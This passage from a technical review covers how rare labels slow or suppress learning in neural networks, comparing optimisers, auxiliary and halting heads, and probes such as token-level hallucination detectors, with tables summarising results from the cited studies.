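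Their measure of delay starts when accuracy on all examples reaches a threshold and ends when accuracy on the minority reaches it. They divide this by the time to the first event and call the ratio the catch-up overcost. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they reduced one class from 5,000 images to 4,000, 1,500, 500 or 50. For a threshold of 90%, the results for three of their networks were:

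| Network | 50 images | 500 images | 1,500 images | 4,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (0.5 million parameters) | 450% | 275% | 166% | 0% |
| ResNet18 (11 million) | 292% | 164% | 113% | 0% |
| ResNet101 (42 million) | 145% | 90% | 64% | 0% |

With 50 images, ResNet18's accuracy on the rare class stayed near zero for about 60 passes. Stopping a run when overall accuracy looks good would miss any later improvement on that class. In a two-class version of the experiment, overall accuracy reached 99% after 100 passes, but accuracy on the minority class took 140 passes to reach 99% from a random start and 600 from a deliberately bad one. These accuracies are on the training data, and a network that fits 50 images may have memorised them, so the figures measure how long fitting takes, not how well the network generalises to new examples of the rare class.

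Bachoc and colleagues also derive minimum training times, but these grow slowly as the minority gets weaker. In their worked example, making the minority 100 times weaker raises the number of steps needed just to reach the majority's solution from about 525 to 990. The majority's curvature stays fixed in that example, but in logistic regression with a rare positive class, the curvature shrinks as the base rate π falls, and the delay grows almost in proportion to 1/π.

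### What the choice of optimiser changes

Plain gradient descent is slow here because its steps are proportional to the gradient. Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient, so a gradient that is consistently 25 times smaller produces a step of about the same size. Theorists often study a simplified version of Adam, sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient.

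In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) apply this to language models, where most words are rare. Under gradient descent, the loss fell more slowly on rare words than on frequent ones, and Adam was less sensitive to word frequency. They found the same difference between the optimizers in image networks and linear models. For a linear model with cross-entropy, they show that gradients and curvatures shrink together for rare classes, as in the derivation above. They also prove that gradient descent converges slowly on those classes and sign descent does not.

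Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, extend the comparison to minorities that nobody has labelled. They write ψ for the strength of the minority's part of the loss, which is roughly proportional to the minority's share of the data. They bound the time until training first reaches a region where a step could favour some minority of that strength over the majority. The bound grows as 1/ψ² for gradient descent, as 1/ψ for sign descent and spectral descent, and as log(1/ψ) for Newton's method. Spectral descent is an idealised form of Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the strength of an update across the directions of a weight matrix.

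These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that one optimiser always reaches the region sooner. Entering the region also does not mean that the model has learned the actual minority. In linear regression, where Lezane and colleagues could measure the time directly, the bounds suggest that gradient descent's disadvantage against sign descent should grow as 1/ψ. It grew as 1/ψ^0.90 on one data set but only as 1/ψ^0.37 on another, which is far from the prediction.

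Their tests on classifiers used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), AdamW (a variant of Adam with a different way of shrinking weights) and Muon, all without momentum:

| Task and measure | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover, hidden minority of 1.6%: accuracy on minority | 51.4% | 63.9% | – |
| Forest cover: accuracy on majority | 88.3% | 91.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10 with one class made rare: accuracy on minority | 86.0% | 91.8% | 96.5% |
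| CIFAR-10: accuracy on majority | 92.9% | 95.5% | 98.4% |

AdamW beat SGD on forest cover by 12.5 percentage points for the minority and 2.7 for the majority. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over the first 30 iterations, and both groups passed 99% after iteration 40, so they show a difference in speed, not in the final result. Each optimiser ran at its own fixed learning rate, so better tuning might narrow the gaps. The contrast was sharper in a small language model, where the loss on the rarest 5% of tokens rose at first and then fell under AdamW and Muon, but rose throughout the experiment under SGD.

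AdamW does not remove the delay. In preliminary runs, Bachoc and colleagues found that AdamW needed a similar relative increase in training before the minority class caught up, as did XGBoost, which builds decision trees instead of a network.

AdamW also does not guarantee a good result for the rare classes at the end. Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, used it to train Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that takes images and text, on ten frequent and ten rare classes. Many of the rare classes had a frequent look-alike. After six passes, recall was:

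| Data set | Images per frequent and rare class | Recall, frequent | Recall, rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 750 and 5 | 98.2% | 65.7% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 29 and 1 | 91.5% | 40.8% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 60 and 2 | 94.1% | 35.5% |
| Stanford Dogs | 100 and 2 | 95.7% | 57.0% |

This model recognises the frequent classes very well, so it is not a constant predictor. It behaves more like one when a rare class resembles a frequent class, because it then tends to choose the frequent one. Consistent with this, recall on rare classes fell as the imbalance grew and as the rare classes looked more like the frequent ones. It often fell below its level before this training.

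The model still held information about the rare classes. When Ben Baruch and colleagues removed the change that training had made to the model's layers, recall on the rare classes of Food-101 rose from 67.9% to 89.2%. On FGVC-Aircraft it more than doubled, from 34.3% to 77.7%. Part of the suppression may be correct for the training mix. With 150 images of one dish for each image of its look-alike, a calibrated model should choose the rare dish only when the evidence favours it by more than 150 to 1. That threshold is too high for a test set with equal numbers of each dish, where images of the rare dish that fall below it count as errors.

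### Whether the constant is a local minimum

For a linear probe, cross-entropy is a convex function of the weights and the bias, so every local minimum is a global one. A common explanation for the stall, that the model "cannot escape this local minimum", is therefore wrong for a linear probe. The forum user with 1,000 image labels gave this explanation in *BCEWithLogitsLoss requires using pos_weight (not needed in TensorFlow/optax)*. The constant is a minimum only if the gradient there is zero, which happens only if the two classes have the same mean input. In that case no linear probe can achieve a lower loss on those data.

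A linear probe that stays at the baseline therefore has a more ordinary problem, and a few runs can identify it.

- **The steps are too small or too few.** Fit the same data with a second-order solver. If its loss falls well below the baseline, the original run was just slow.
- **A stopping rule ended the run.** With the single feature from the earlier example, a base rate of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, the loss at first falls by about 0.00001 per step. If a pass through the data takes 100 steps, a rule that demands an improvement of 0.001 per pass will stop training at the constant. Rules based on the gradient can fail too. A solver that stops when every gradient is below 0.0001 may accept the constant once the base rate is about that low.
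- **The penalty is too strong.** Refit with a much weaker one and compare the losses on held-out data. Training loss is no guide here, because a probe with more features than examples can usually fit any labels.
- **The features carry no linear information.** If positives and negatives have the same mean but the positives are more spread out, a linear probe can't use the difference. A squared feature or a hidden layer could.

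The loss of a deeper network is not convex, and training can get stuck. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, a layer can output zero for every example. The network's output is then constant, the weights before that output have no gradient, and small changes to them don't change the loss. A two-layer linear network with all weights at zero also has no gradient for its weights, but a small change in the right direction lowers the loss, so this point is a saddle point and not a minimum.

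The forum user's network had 18 layers, so the constant answer could have been a true minimum, but slow training could explain the report just as well. With a base rate of 0.001, π(1 − π) is 250 times smaller than for a balanced label. PyTorch's loss also averages over the 1,000 labels, which divides the gradient for each label's output weights by another 1,000. TensorFlow's categorical loss, which the user found to work without adjustment, does not divide by the number of labels. The combined factor of 250,000 would slow plain SGD severely and affect Adam much less, but the user did not name an optimiser. Raising the weight on positives helped, but it would have helped in either case, so the recovery does not show that the constant answer was a minimum.

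### Starting the output bias at the base rate

Setting the output bias so that the model initially predicts the base rate, as Karpathy advises, removes the first phase of training. Lin, Goyal and colleagues made this technique well known in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017). Their detector scores about 100,000 candidate locations in each image, nearly all of them background. They set the final bias to −4.6, so the initial predicted probability of an object at each location is π = 0.01. This cuts the initial loss on each background location from 0.693 to about 0.010.

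Without this bias, training with ordinary cross-entropy diverged. With it, the detector reached an average precision of 30.2 on COCO, a standard benchmark for finding objects in photographs. Weighting the classes raised this to 31.1, and focal loss, which reduces the loss on examples the model already gets right, raised it to 34.0. The exact value of π made little difference. However, the bias fixed unstable training, not a stall at the constant answer.

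Starting the bias at the right value helps a linear probe in two further ways. First, it lets the feature's weight grow from the first step. While p is still 0.5, the best weight for the feature in the earlier example is only 0.04 instead of 1, because the gradient is the same as at the constant answer but the curvature is 25 times higher. Second, it can save many steps with Adam, which moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.001, the bias needs about 4,600 steps to move from 0 to −4.6.

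With the new starting point, the gradient for the weights is still π(1 − π) times the distance between the class means, plain gradient descent is as slow as before, and a fixed penalty still suppresses the rare signal. Recall starts at zero instead of falling to it. The loss curve is easier to read because it starts near the baseline. With class weights, the bias should start at ln(π_w/(1 − π_w)) instead.

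## Rare labels in auxiliary heads trained alongside a main task

Training with an auxiliary head minimises a total loss in which a factor λ weights the auxiliary part:

total loss = main loss + λ × auxiliary loss

Suppose the auxiliary label is binary with base rate π. A head that outputs π for every input has the baseline loss H(π), and a perfect head has a loss of zero. Learning to tell the classes apart can therefore lower the auxiliary term by at most λH(π). With λ = 0.1 and π = 0.01, the maximum reduction is 0.1 × 0.056 = 0.0056 nats.

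The head's output bias can lower the total by much more. These are the figures for λ = 0.1 and a head that starts by outputting 0.5:

| Base rate π | Reduction in the total from learning the base rate | Largest possible further reduction, λH(π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.069 |
| 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.0056 |
| 0.001 | 0.069 | 0.0008 |

Few heads get close to zero loss, so the actual gain is usually even smaller. At a base rate of 0.01, a head with a normalised score of 0.1 has lowered the total loss by only 0.00056 since it learned to predict the base rate.

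The limit applies only to the auxiliary term. Learning the rare label may also improve the shared layers and so lower the main loss, which is often why engineers add an auxiliary head.

### How little a rare label changes the shared layers

Suppose the auxiliary head is a linear layer that computes a logit z = v·h + b from h, the output of the shared layers. Each example's gradient with respect to h is λ(p − y)v, where λ is the weight on the auxiliary loss, p is the predicted probability and y is the label. If the head outputs the base rate π because its weights v are close to zero, this gradient is also close to zero. Even if v is not small, the average size of p − y is about 2π(1 − π) when p is near π, or 0.02 when 1% of labels are positive. With λ = 0.1, the average gradient size is about 250 times smaller than for a balanced binary main task whose head has weights of the same size and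 outputs 0.5.

The shared layers therefore learn mostly what the main task needs. The auxiliary head can use any of those features that also indicate the rare label, but the auxiliary loss does little to make the shared layers learn others.

A small λ also slows the head's training under plain gradient descent. The one-feature probe from the previous section needed 700 steps to reach half its final weight at a base rate of 0.01, and with λ = 0.1 it would need about 7,000. An L2 penalty of 0.01 on the total loss would then shrink the weight to 9% of its unpenalised size, compared with half at λ = 1. Adam largely cancels the effect of λ on the head's own weights, because their gradients come only from the auxiliary loss. In the shared layers, Adam rescales the sum of the main and auxiliary gradients, so the auxiliary part of that sum stays small.

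### Stopping and tuning on the total loss

Early stopping usually keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Suppose the main loss rises by 0.006 between the tenth and the thirtieth pass through the data, while the head goes from predicting the base rate to separating the classes perfectly. With λ = 0.1 and π = 0.01, the total loss is lower at the tenth pass, so early stopping keeps that checkpoint, whose head predicts only the base rate.

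Tuning λ by the total loss is worse, because each value of λ defines a different total. If the head outputs a constant, reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the total by 0.0050 without any change in the model. Perfect discrimination at λ = 0.1 would lower it by only slightly more. The total is lowest at λ = 0, where the head does not train.

It is better to log the main loss and the unweighted auxiliary loss separately, each with its own baseline. An engineer can then choose λ using both the main task's results and the head's normalised score. If the two are best at different points in training, one option is to freeze the main task's best checkpoint and retrain the head on top.

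### How UNREAL made rare rewards common

A reinforcement learning agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, which may come only once in hundreds of steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, an agent given several auxiliary tasks to help it learn when rewards are this rare. One of them, reward prediction, was a classification task with a rare label.

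The reward-prediction head received three consecutive frames of the game. The agent's own image-processing layers encoded each frame. A small network then combined the three encodings and predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. The loss was cross-entropy over these three classes, with λ = 1.

UNREAL stored its 2,000 most recent steps in a replay buffer. Jaderberg and colleagues split the buffer into steps with a reward and steps without one, and sampled equally from both, so half of the head's training examples had a non-zero reward. If 1% of steps bring a reward, and every reward is positive, the baseline loss is 0.056 with ordinary sampling and 0.693 with equal sampling. With equal sampling, it can reach 1.04 if negative rewards are also common. The head can therefore reduce its loss far more by learning to predict which steps bring a reward. Equal sampling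 also raises the gradient factor π(1 − π).

Equal sampling also distorts the head's probabilities, because it trains the head as though half of all steps brought a reward. This did no harm in UNREAL, because the head served only to shape the shared layers and the agent never used its predictions. When Jaderberg and colleagues replayed past steps to train the estimate of future reward, which the agent did use, they did not skew the sampling.

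On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional game environments, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for the basic agent. It also reached the basic agent's best score about ten times faster. These figures are for all the auxiliary tasks together. Reward prediction improved the results, but the ablations add or remove whole tasks, so they don't show how much equal sampling contributed.

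An auxiliary loss for reconstructing the input image sped up the agent's early learning but made its final scores worse. Jaderberg and colleagues suspected that the loss put too much emphasis on irrelevant parts of the scene, because rewarding objects are rarely visible.

Equal sampling can only repeat rewards that the agent has already found. If each step has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing a reward, a buffer of 2,000 steps contains no rewards about 14% of the time. Otherwise, the head is trained on the same few reward examples repeatedly.

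Moschopoulos, Lazaridis and colleagues (2023), in *Lucy-SKG*, kept the three-class task for an agent that plays the car-football game Rocket League, but changed the rewards instead of the sampling. Their learning algorithm trains on fresh experience from the current policy, so they had no replay buffer to split. They gave the agent a dense reward, for example for moving the ball closer to the goal, so it received a signal without having to wait for a goal. With reward prediction, a simple test agent's average reward levelled off after about 100 million steps, compared with 200 million without it. The full agent, which was also trained to reconstruct its observations, beat a version without auxiliary tasks by 300 matches to 73.

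### Heads that decide when to stop computing

Many recent models use an extra head to decide how much computation an input needs. For example, the head may predict the probability that the current answer is right, and the model stops if that probability is high enough. Either outcome can be rare, depending on the label and the stage of training.

In *TABSWIFT*, Liu and Ye (2026) added such heads to a 24-layer network that makes predictions from tables. After each layer, one head predicts the answer and an exit head predicts whether that answer is correct. The exit head's cross-entropy loss has a weight of λ = 0.5 for classification and 1.0 for regression. Liu and Ye suggest weighting positives (correct answers) more heavily if they are rare, but do not report how often positives are rare. In classification, the share of positives at a layer is the accuracy of that layer's answers. Accuracy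 after all 24 layers averaged 84% on their benchmark, so the rarer label is probably "wrong" near the end of the network.

In TabSwift, an exit head that had learned only the base rate would be easy to miss from accuracy alone. If it output 0.84 for every input, it would never reach the stopping thresholds of 0.9 and above that Liu and Ye tested, so every input would pass through all 24 layers and accuracy would be as high as the network can achieve. The failure would be easier to see in the average number of layers used. At a threshold of 0.95, the trained exit heads stopped after 14.1 layers on average, and accuracy fell only from 0.840 to 0.837.

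Liu and Ye froze the network before adding the exit heads, so a failed head could not have damaged it. In *RecurTrace*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) likewise froze a language model that can run three of its middle layers repeatedly while they trained a halting head to predict whether further loops would lower the loss on the answer by more than 0.01.

After the second loop, more loops would have helped on only 153 (6.4%) of 2,400 test questions in mathematics, so always predicting that base rate would give a loss of 0.237. The auxiliary head had an AUROC of 0.74. At a threshold of 0.5, it sent about 65 questions on to a third loop, about 55 of them correctly, for a precision of 85% and a recall of 36%. This raised accuracy to 56.9%, from 54.7% with two loops for every question.

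Most of the improvement over a single loop came from a fixed rule that gives every question at least two loops. The rule added 114 correct answers, and the head added another 53. Without the rule, the head stopped after 1.06 loops on average. Its AUROC after the first loop was 0.76, so it was using its input, but few probabilities exceed 0.5 when a label is rare.

Wang and colleagues also trained the same head with two older methods, ACT and PonderNet, which penalise long computation. With both methods, the head stopped after one loop on every question, at all three penalty strengths tested for each. They explain that few questions benefit from more loops, so the penalty outweighs the signal from those that do. They limit this conclusion to heads added to a frozen model. The identical loop counts mean that the head's decisions were constant, but the scores behind them may still have varied.

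### When test accuracy does not depend on the head

In some small models that solve puzzles by repeatedly improving an answer, the halting head is trained jointly with the rest of the network. In the Tiny Recursive Model, from *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), the halting label is 1 if the whole current answer is correct. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) writes the loss at each step as the cross-entropy of the answer plus that of the halting label, so λ is 1. Positive labels are very rare at first because an untrained network almost never solves a whole Sudoku. They become common if training succeeds.

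Jolicoeur-Martineau uses the halting head only during training, to move on from puzzles the model has already solved. At test time the model always runs all 16 steps. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that the released code of an earlier model of this kind also almost always runs the full number of steps in evaluation. Test accuracy therefore does not directly measure how well the halting head predicts. If the head always predicted "not solved", the model would run 16 steps on every puzzle in training, but it might still score well once trained.

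Training time can reveal that an auxiliary head has learned only the base rate. In *Think Before You Paint* (2026), a halting head cut the training of one Sudoku model from 72 hours to 26, although each iteration took about as long as before. Training skipped the steps that the head predicted would not help, so a head that never made this prediction would have saved no time.

A more direct test is to let the head decide when the finished model stops, and to compare the result with stopping every input after the same average number of steps, as a constant head could do. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) made this comparison for compressed versions of two such models. On mazes, the halting heads stopped 4.9 to 7.9 times earlier with almost no loss of accuracy. Stopping at the matching fixed depth lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points on the Tiny Recursive Model and by 2.4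 on the other, so these heads clearly respond to their input.

An auxiliary head can learn more than the base rate even when λ is small. In *Speed is Confidence*, Dillon (2026) trained a Tiny Recursive Model with λ = 0.05 on the halting loss. While one answer in ten is correct, perfect halting predictions would lower the total loss by at most 0.016 compared with predicting the base rate. The heads were still informative. When several models worked on the same Sudoku in different orientations, taking the answer of whichever run halted first gave 97.2% accuracy, against 91.5% for averaging their predictions. If the heads' outputs had been constant, the halting times would not have helped identify the correct answer.

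### When the shared layers are nearly constant

The shared layers can also lose the information a head needs. If they produce nearly the same activations for every input, any head on top of them will give nearly the same output for every input. A study of speech anti-spoofing, the detection of synthetic voices, shows how easily researchers can overlook this problem.

Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Not Invariance*, trained one detector with plain cross-entropy and with seven alternatives, each from three random starting points. Six alternatives added an auxiliary loss, mostly to make the detector less sensitive to noise and filtering. The seventh used label smoothing instead. They then examined the activations of all 24 trained detectors on 300 real and 300 synthetic recordings, and found that the activations were nearly constant in four runs.

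| Measurement | Four collapsed runs | Other 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Spread: average distance between different recordings | 0.01–0.17 | 1.85–13.82 |
| Silhouette (separation of the classes) | 0.002–0.011 | 0.057 or more |
| Fisher ratio (separation of the classes) | 0.8–2.6 | 3.9 or more |
| Displacement: average distance between a recording and its altered copy | 0.01–0.12 | 1.09–8.44 |
| Displacement divided by spread | 0.57–0.70 | 0.40–0.75 |
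| Equal error rate, average of five data sets | 0.48–0.53 | up to 0.575 |

The spread, the silhouette and the Fisher ratio all showed the collapse. The displacement was misleading, because a low value is supposed to mean that noise hardly affects the detector, and so the collapsed runs appeared to be the best. Dividing displacement by spread removed that false advantage, but the ratio for those runs looked normal.

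The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate, and 0.5 is chance. The collapsed runs were close to chance, but so were some runs that had not collapsed, including one that did worse than the collapsed runs. t-SNE, a common method for plotting activations in two dimensions, also did not reveal the collapse, because it rescales each plot and made even the collapsed runs appear to form healthy clusters.

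Even the collapsed activations held a little information. A linear probe trained on them reached an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.67.

The study did not test whether class imbalance caused the collapse. One of the four collapsed runs used label smoothing instead of an auxiliary loss, so collapse can happen without an auxiliary loss. Three of the four shared a random seed, and Lysikova and colleagues consider the seed as plausible a trigger as the training objective.

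The spread of a rare-label head's outputs is still a useful check. One pass over held-out inputs is enough to compute the standard deviation of the head's logits, or of the activations that feed it. Logits are better than probabilities here. For the one-feature probe at a base rate of 0.01, the logits have a standard deviation of about 1, but the probabilities have one of only about 0.013, which looks almost constant. A small spread may just reflect a small scale, as Lysikova and colleagues point out for activations, so a measure of class separation has to confirm the collapse. A large spread shows only that the output varies, possibly for reasons unrelated to the label.

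### Using an auxiliary task to help a rare label

The rare label can also be in the main task, with a more balanced label in the auxiliary head. Mullapudi, Poms and colleagues proposed this in *Background Splitting* (2021) for finding rare categories of images. Their main data set had 579,184 training photographs of plants and animals. They kept the labels of a few species and marked all other images as "background". With 100 species labelled, 98.3% of the images were background.

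The auxiliary head was trained to sort each image into one of 1,000 categories. An existing image classifier supplied the labels, so nobody had to annotate the images for this task. Many of the labels were wrong for these photographs, but they grouped similar images together. The largest category held only 4.5% of the images, so the entropy of the labels was at least ln(1/0.045), or 3.1 nats. Even with λ = 0.1, the auxiliary term therefore had a baseline of at least 0.31, compared with 0.0019 for the main task on a single species that makes up 0.02% of the images. Most of the loss that the network could remove by telling images apart came from the auxiliary task.

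Mullapudi and colleagues measured mean average precision, which summarises how well a model ranks the images of each species above all others:

| Species labelled | Share of background | Ordinary fine-tuning | With background splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.98% | 10.6 | 52.9 |
| 10 | 99.83% | 9.3 | 44.6 |
| 100 | 98.3% | 38.3 | 47.2 |
| 1,100 | 78.0% | 50.9 | 51.4 |

The first row averages only ten species, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The method also fixes the background's logit instead of learning it, but most of the benefit came from the auxiliary loss. In a separate comparison with 100 species, the auxiliary loss alone raised the score from 36.0 to 46.0, and the fixed logit alone raised it to 41.1.

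The auxiliary task had to teach features that also help to distinguish species, so balanced labels alone were not enough. Adding an auxiliary loss on 1,000 random categories, which are balanced but meaningless, lowered the score from 41.1 to 37.2. Using labels from a classifier of places, such as kitchens and beaches, lowered it to 39.3.

Training the two tasks together also improved the score. When Mullapudi and colleagues instead trained the shared layers on the auxiliary task alone, froze them and then fitted a classifier for the 100 species, the score was 28.3, compared with 47.2 for joint training. The rare labels therefore influenced the shared layers, even though they made up less than 2% of the data.

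## Training probes on rare labels: worked cases

A probe usually takes a frozen model's activations as input, so training on a rare label changes only the probe. If the activations hold information about the label, retraining the probe with better loss weights or more data can still recover it. Several recent studies show how much the results depend on the loss weights, the supply of negatives and the score researchers use for comparison.

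### Narrative categories in BERT

In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to sort the words of the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* into narrative categories. The probe's inputs came from the last layer of BERT, a language model whose representation of a word depends on the surrounding text. The researchers used ChatGPT to label 5,088 tokens (single words and some short phrases) and checked every label by hand. They held back 30% of the tokens for testing and trained the probe with scikit-learn's balanced class weights.

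| Category | Share of tokens | Training tokens | Weight | Test tokens | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others | 70.1% | 2,499 | 0.28 | 1,071 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Character | 23.1% | 824 | 0.86 | 353 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Time | 3.5% | 125 | 5.70 | 54 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Space | 2.7% | 96 | 7.42 | 41 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Causality | 0.5% | 17 | 41.89 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Without weights, the baseline loss for these five categories is 0.83 nats. With balanced weights it is ln 5, or 1.61, which is also the loss of a probe whose parameters are all zero. Any fall in the weighted loss therefore comes from the probe using the input. An unweighted loss would start at the same 1.61 and could fall by 49% while the probe learned only how common each category is.

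Even a normalised score can be high when a probe fails on the rarest category. Suppose a probe classified every token perfectly, except that it could not tell causality from "others". Its unweighted loss would be 0.029, for a normalised score of 0.96. With balanced weights, its loss would be 0.28 and its score 0.83, so the failure would be easier to see.

Bei and colleagues report an accuracy of 94%, compared with 47% for a second probe they trained on random vectors with the same variance as BERT's. This comparison overstates the gain, because always answering "others" would score 70.1%. The second probe scored far below that because the random vectors hold no information about the labels and the balanced weights stopped it from defaulting to "others". The gain over always answering "others" is 24 percentage points instead of 47.

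Accuracy also reveals little about the rare categories. A classifier that recognised characters perfectly and called everything else "others" would score 93%. Macro-averaged recall is more informative here because it weights each category equally. The BERT probe scored 0.83 on this measure, while a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 0.20.

The probe did learn something about causality. Its precision of 0.50 and recall of 0.75 imply that it flagged 12 test tokens as causality, 6 of them correctly, and missed 2. That precision is about 95 times the category's share of the test set. But the test set had only eight causality tokens, so one more miss would have lowered recall to 0.625.

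As Bei and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may have learned particular words rather than a general idea of cause. The 25 causality tokens include only seven different words: "for" (11 times), "therefore" (6), "because" (3), "since" (2), and "consequently", "thereby" and "so" (once each). The researchers split the data by token, so the same words could appear in both training and testing.

The label for the word "for" depends on context, but the annotators applied it inconsistently. They marked the word as causality in "what an establishment it would be for one of them" and as "others" in "What a fine thing for our girls". Balanced weights increase the effect of such inconsistencies on training, because the 17 causality tokens in the training set carry a fifth of the total weight, and each counts as much as 147 tokens from "others".

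When the probe missed a token from a rare category, it nearly always chose "others". It did so for 10 of the 11 missed time tokens, 12 of the 14 missed space tokens and both missed causality tokens. This may be because "others" contains many of the same words in different uses, such as "for" and "into". Bei and colleagues interpret the errors as a remaining bias towards the majority class, but that seems less likely because balanced weights give every category the same total weight, so the size of "others" should no longer bias the probe.

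Bei and colleagues argue that an unweighted probe could reach a low loss by mostly predicting "others", but every probe they report uses balanced weights, so we can't tell what the weights contributed. Fitting an unweighted probe for comparison would have taken one extra run. They also trained with L-BFGS, a second-order solver that quickly moves away from a constant prediction. An unweighted probe might well have found the rare categories too, while flagging fewer tokens, with lower recall and higher precision.

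### Weighting tokens to detect hallucinations

Language models sometimes include invented details, known as hallucinations, in otherwise accurate text. A token-level detector estimates the probability that each token is part of a hallucination. Most tokens are not, so positive labels are rare.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. Their loss gives a weight of 10 to every token inside an annotated entity, whether real or invented, and a weight of 1 to every other token. The usual practice is to give extra weight only to positives.

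Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 200 are part of entities, and 50 of those 200 are part of hallucinated entities. A probe could learn to recognise entities without learning which are hallucinated. It would then assign a low probability of hallucination to background tokens and the same higher probability to every entity token.

| Weights | Best constant | Reduction in loss from recognising entities only |
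|---|---|---|
| All tokens 1 | 0.05 | 43% |
| Hallucinated tokens 10, all others 1 | 0.34 | 62% |
| All entity tokens 10, background 1 | 0.18 | 14% |

With unweighted tokens, this probe would have a normalised score of 0.43, even though it could not tell a real name from an invented one. Weighting only the hallucinated tokens makes the problem worse. Obeso and colleagues' scheme reduces it by putting most of the weight on distinguishing real entities from hallucinated ones.

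Their loss also has a second term, computed once per entity from the highest probability that the probe gives any token in it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, so it makes little sense to demand a high probability for "born". For a hallucinated entity, one token with a high probability is enough to satisfy this term. For a real entity, all tokens must have low ones. The total is

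(1 − ω) × weighted token loss + ω × entity loss

where ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. The token loss gives the probe dense feedback early on. By the end only the entity loss remains, which ignores background tokens altogether, so the weight of 10 no longer has any effect.

On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 for telling hallucinated entities from real ones, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, a measure of how much the model's repeated answers vary in meaning. At a false positive rate of 10%, the probe's recall was 65%. Adding small trainable adapters to the language model raised the AUROC to 0.90 and the recall to 72%, which Obeso and colleagues still consider too low for deployment. The evaluation covers only entities, so a probe can't do well on it by recognising background tokens. The results are for the whole recipe and don't isolate the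 effect of the weight.

Label errors also limit how well a probe can learn. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the entities using web search. In passages with planted mistakes, it caught 80.6% of the mistakes but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If one entity in ten were hallucinated, an annotator with these error rates would be right about only 36% of the entities it flagged. Giving positives extra weight would then amplify labels that are mostly wrong. Annotation therefore has to be more accurate when positives are rarer, especially in avoiding false alarms.

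### A test of weighted against unweighted training

In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without weighting. They fine-tuned whole language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to mark errors in solutions to math problems. They found that the detector was biased towards low outputs because few tokens had high hallucination scores.

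Their remedy multiplies the positive part of the loss by the share of tokens that are not hallucinated, and the negative part by the share that are. If 5% of tokens are hallucinated, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. That is the same 19-to-1 ratio as PyTorch's recommended pos_weight of 19, but the baseline loss is 0.066 instead of 1.32. The unweighted baseline is 0.199, so weighting can lower or raise the baseline, depending on the scale of the weights.

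The published formula computes these shares within each response. If applied as written, a response with no hallucinated tokens gives the negative part a weight of zero, so its loss is zero whatever the detector outputs. The detector would then learn nothing from the error-free solutions that Min and colleagues added to balance their data. Computing the shares over a whole batch or the whole training set would avoid this.

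For the comparison, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model both ways and tested it on four sets of math problems. On solutions with errors, they measured F1, which combines precision and recall. On solutions without errors, they measured the percentage of tokens the detector left unflagged. A detector that never flagged anything would score 0 on the first measure and 100 on the second. An untrained 0.6-billion-parameter model came close on one benchmark, scoring 9.9 and 98.9.

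Min and colleagues held the second measure at about 96 for both detectors, so each raised false alarms on about 4% of the tokens in correct solutions. The weighted detector had the higher F1 on all four benchmarks. Matching the false alarm rates is important because weighting raises a detector's outputs. At a fixed threshold, the detector then flags more tokens and may find more errors without separating the classes any better. With the rates matched, the gain is probably more than a shift in the outputs, though the evidence comes from one model family and one kind of task.

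The final 8-billion-parameter detector reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on tokens from the incorrect solutions. The best of the models that labeled its training data reached 0.79 to 0.85.

### When a later step needs weighted scores

In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) looked for hallucinations in answers that a model bases on retrieved documents. Their detector processes the same answer with and without the documents and compares the activations, on the theory that the documents should affect a well-grounded token more than a hallucinated one. A small network classifies each token, and its loss weights positives by the ratio of negatives to positives in the training set.

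Across three language models, the detector's AUROC was 0.92 to 0.94 on RAGTruth, a data set with human annotations. Its average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was only 0.55 to 0.59. On HalluRAG, a data set with coarser labels, AUROC was lower (0.82 to 0.84) but average precision was higher (0.73 to 0.77), probably because HalluRAG has a higher base rate. A scorer with no information has an average precision about equal to the base rate. The weakest method in the comparison, with AUROCs just below 0.5, had an average precision of about 0.05 on RAGTruth and 0.27 on HalluRAG.

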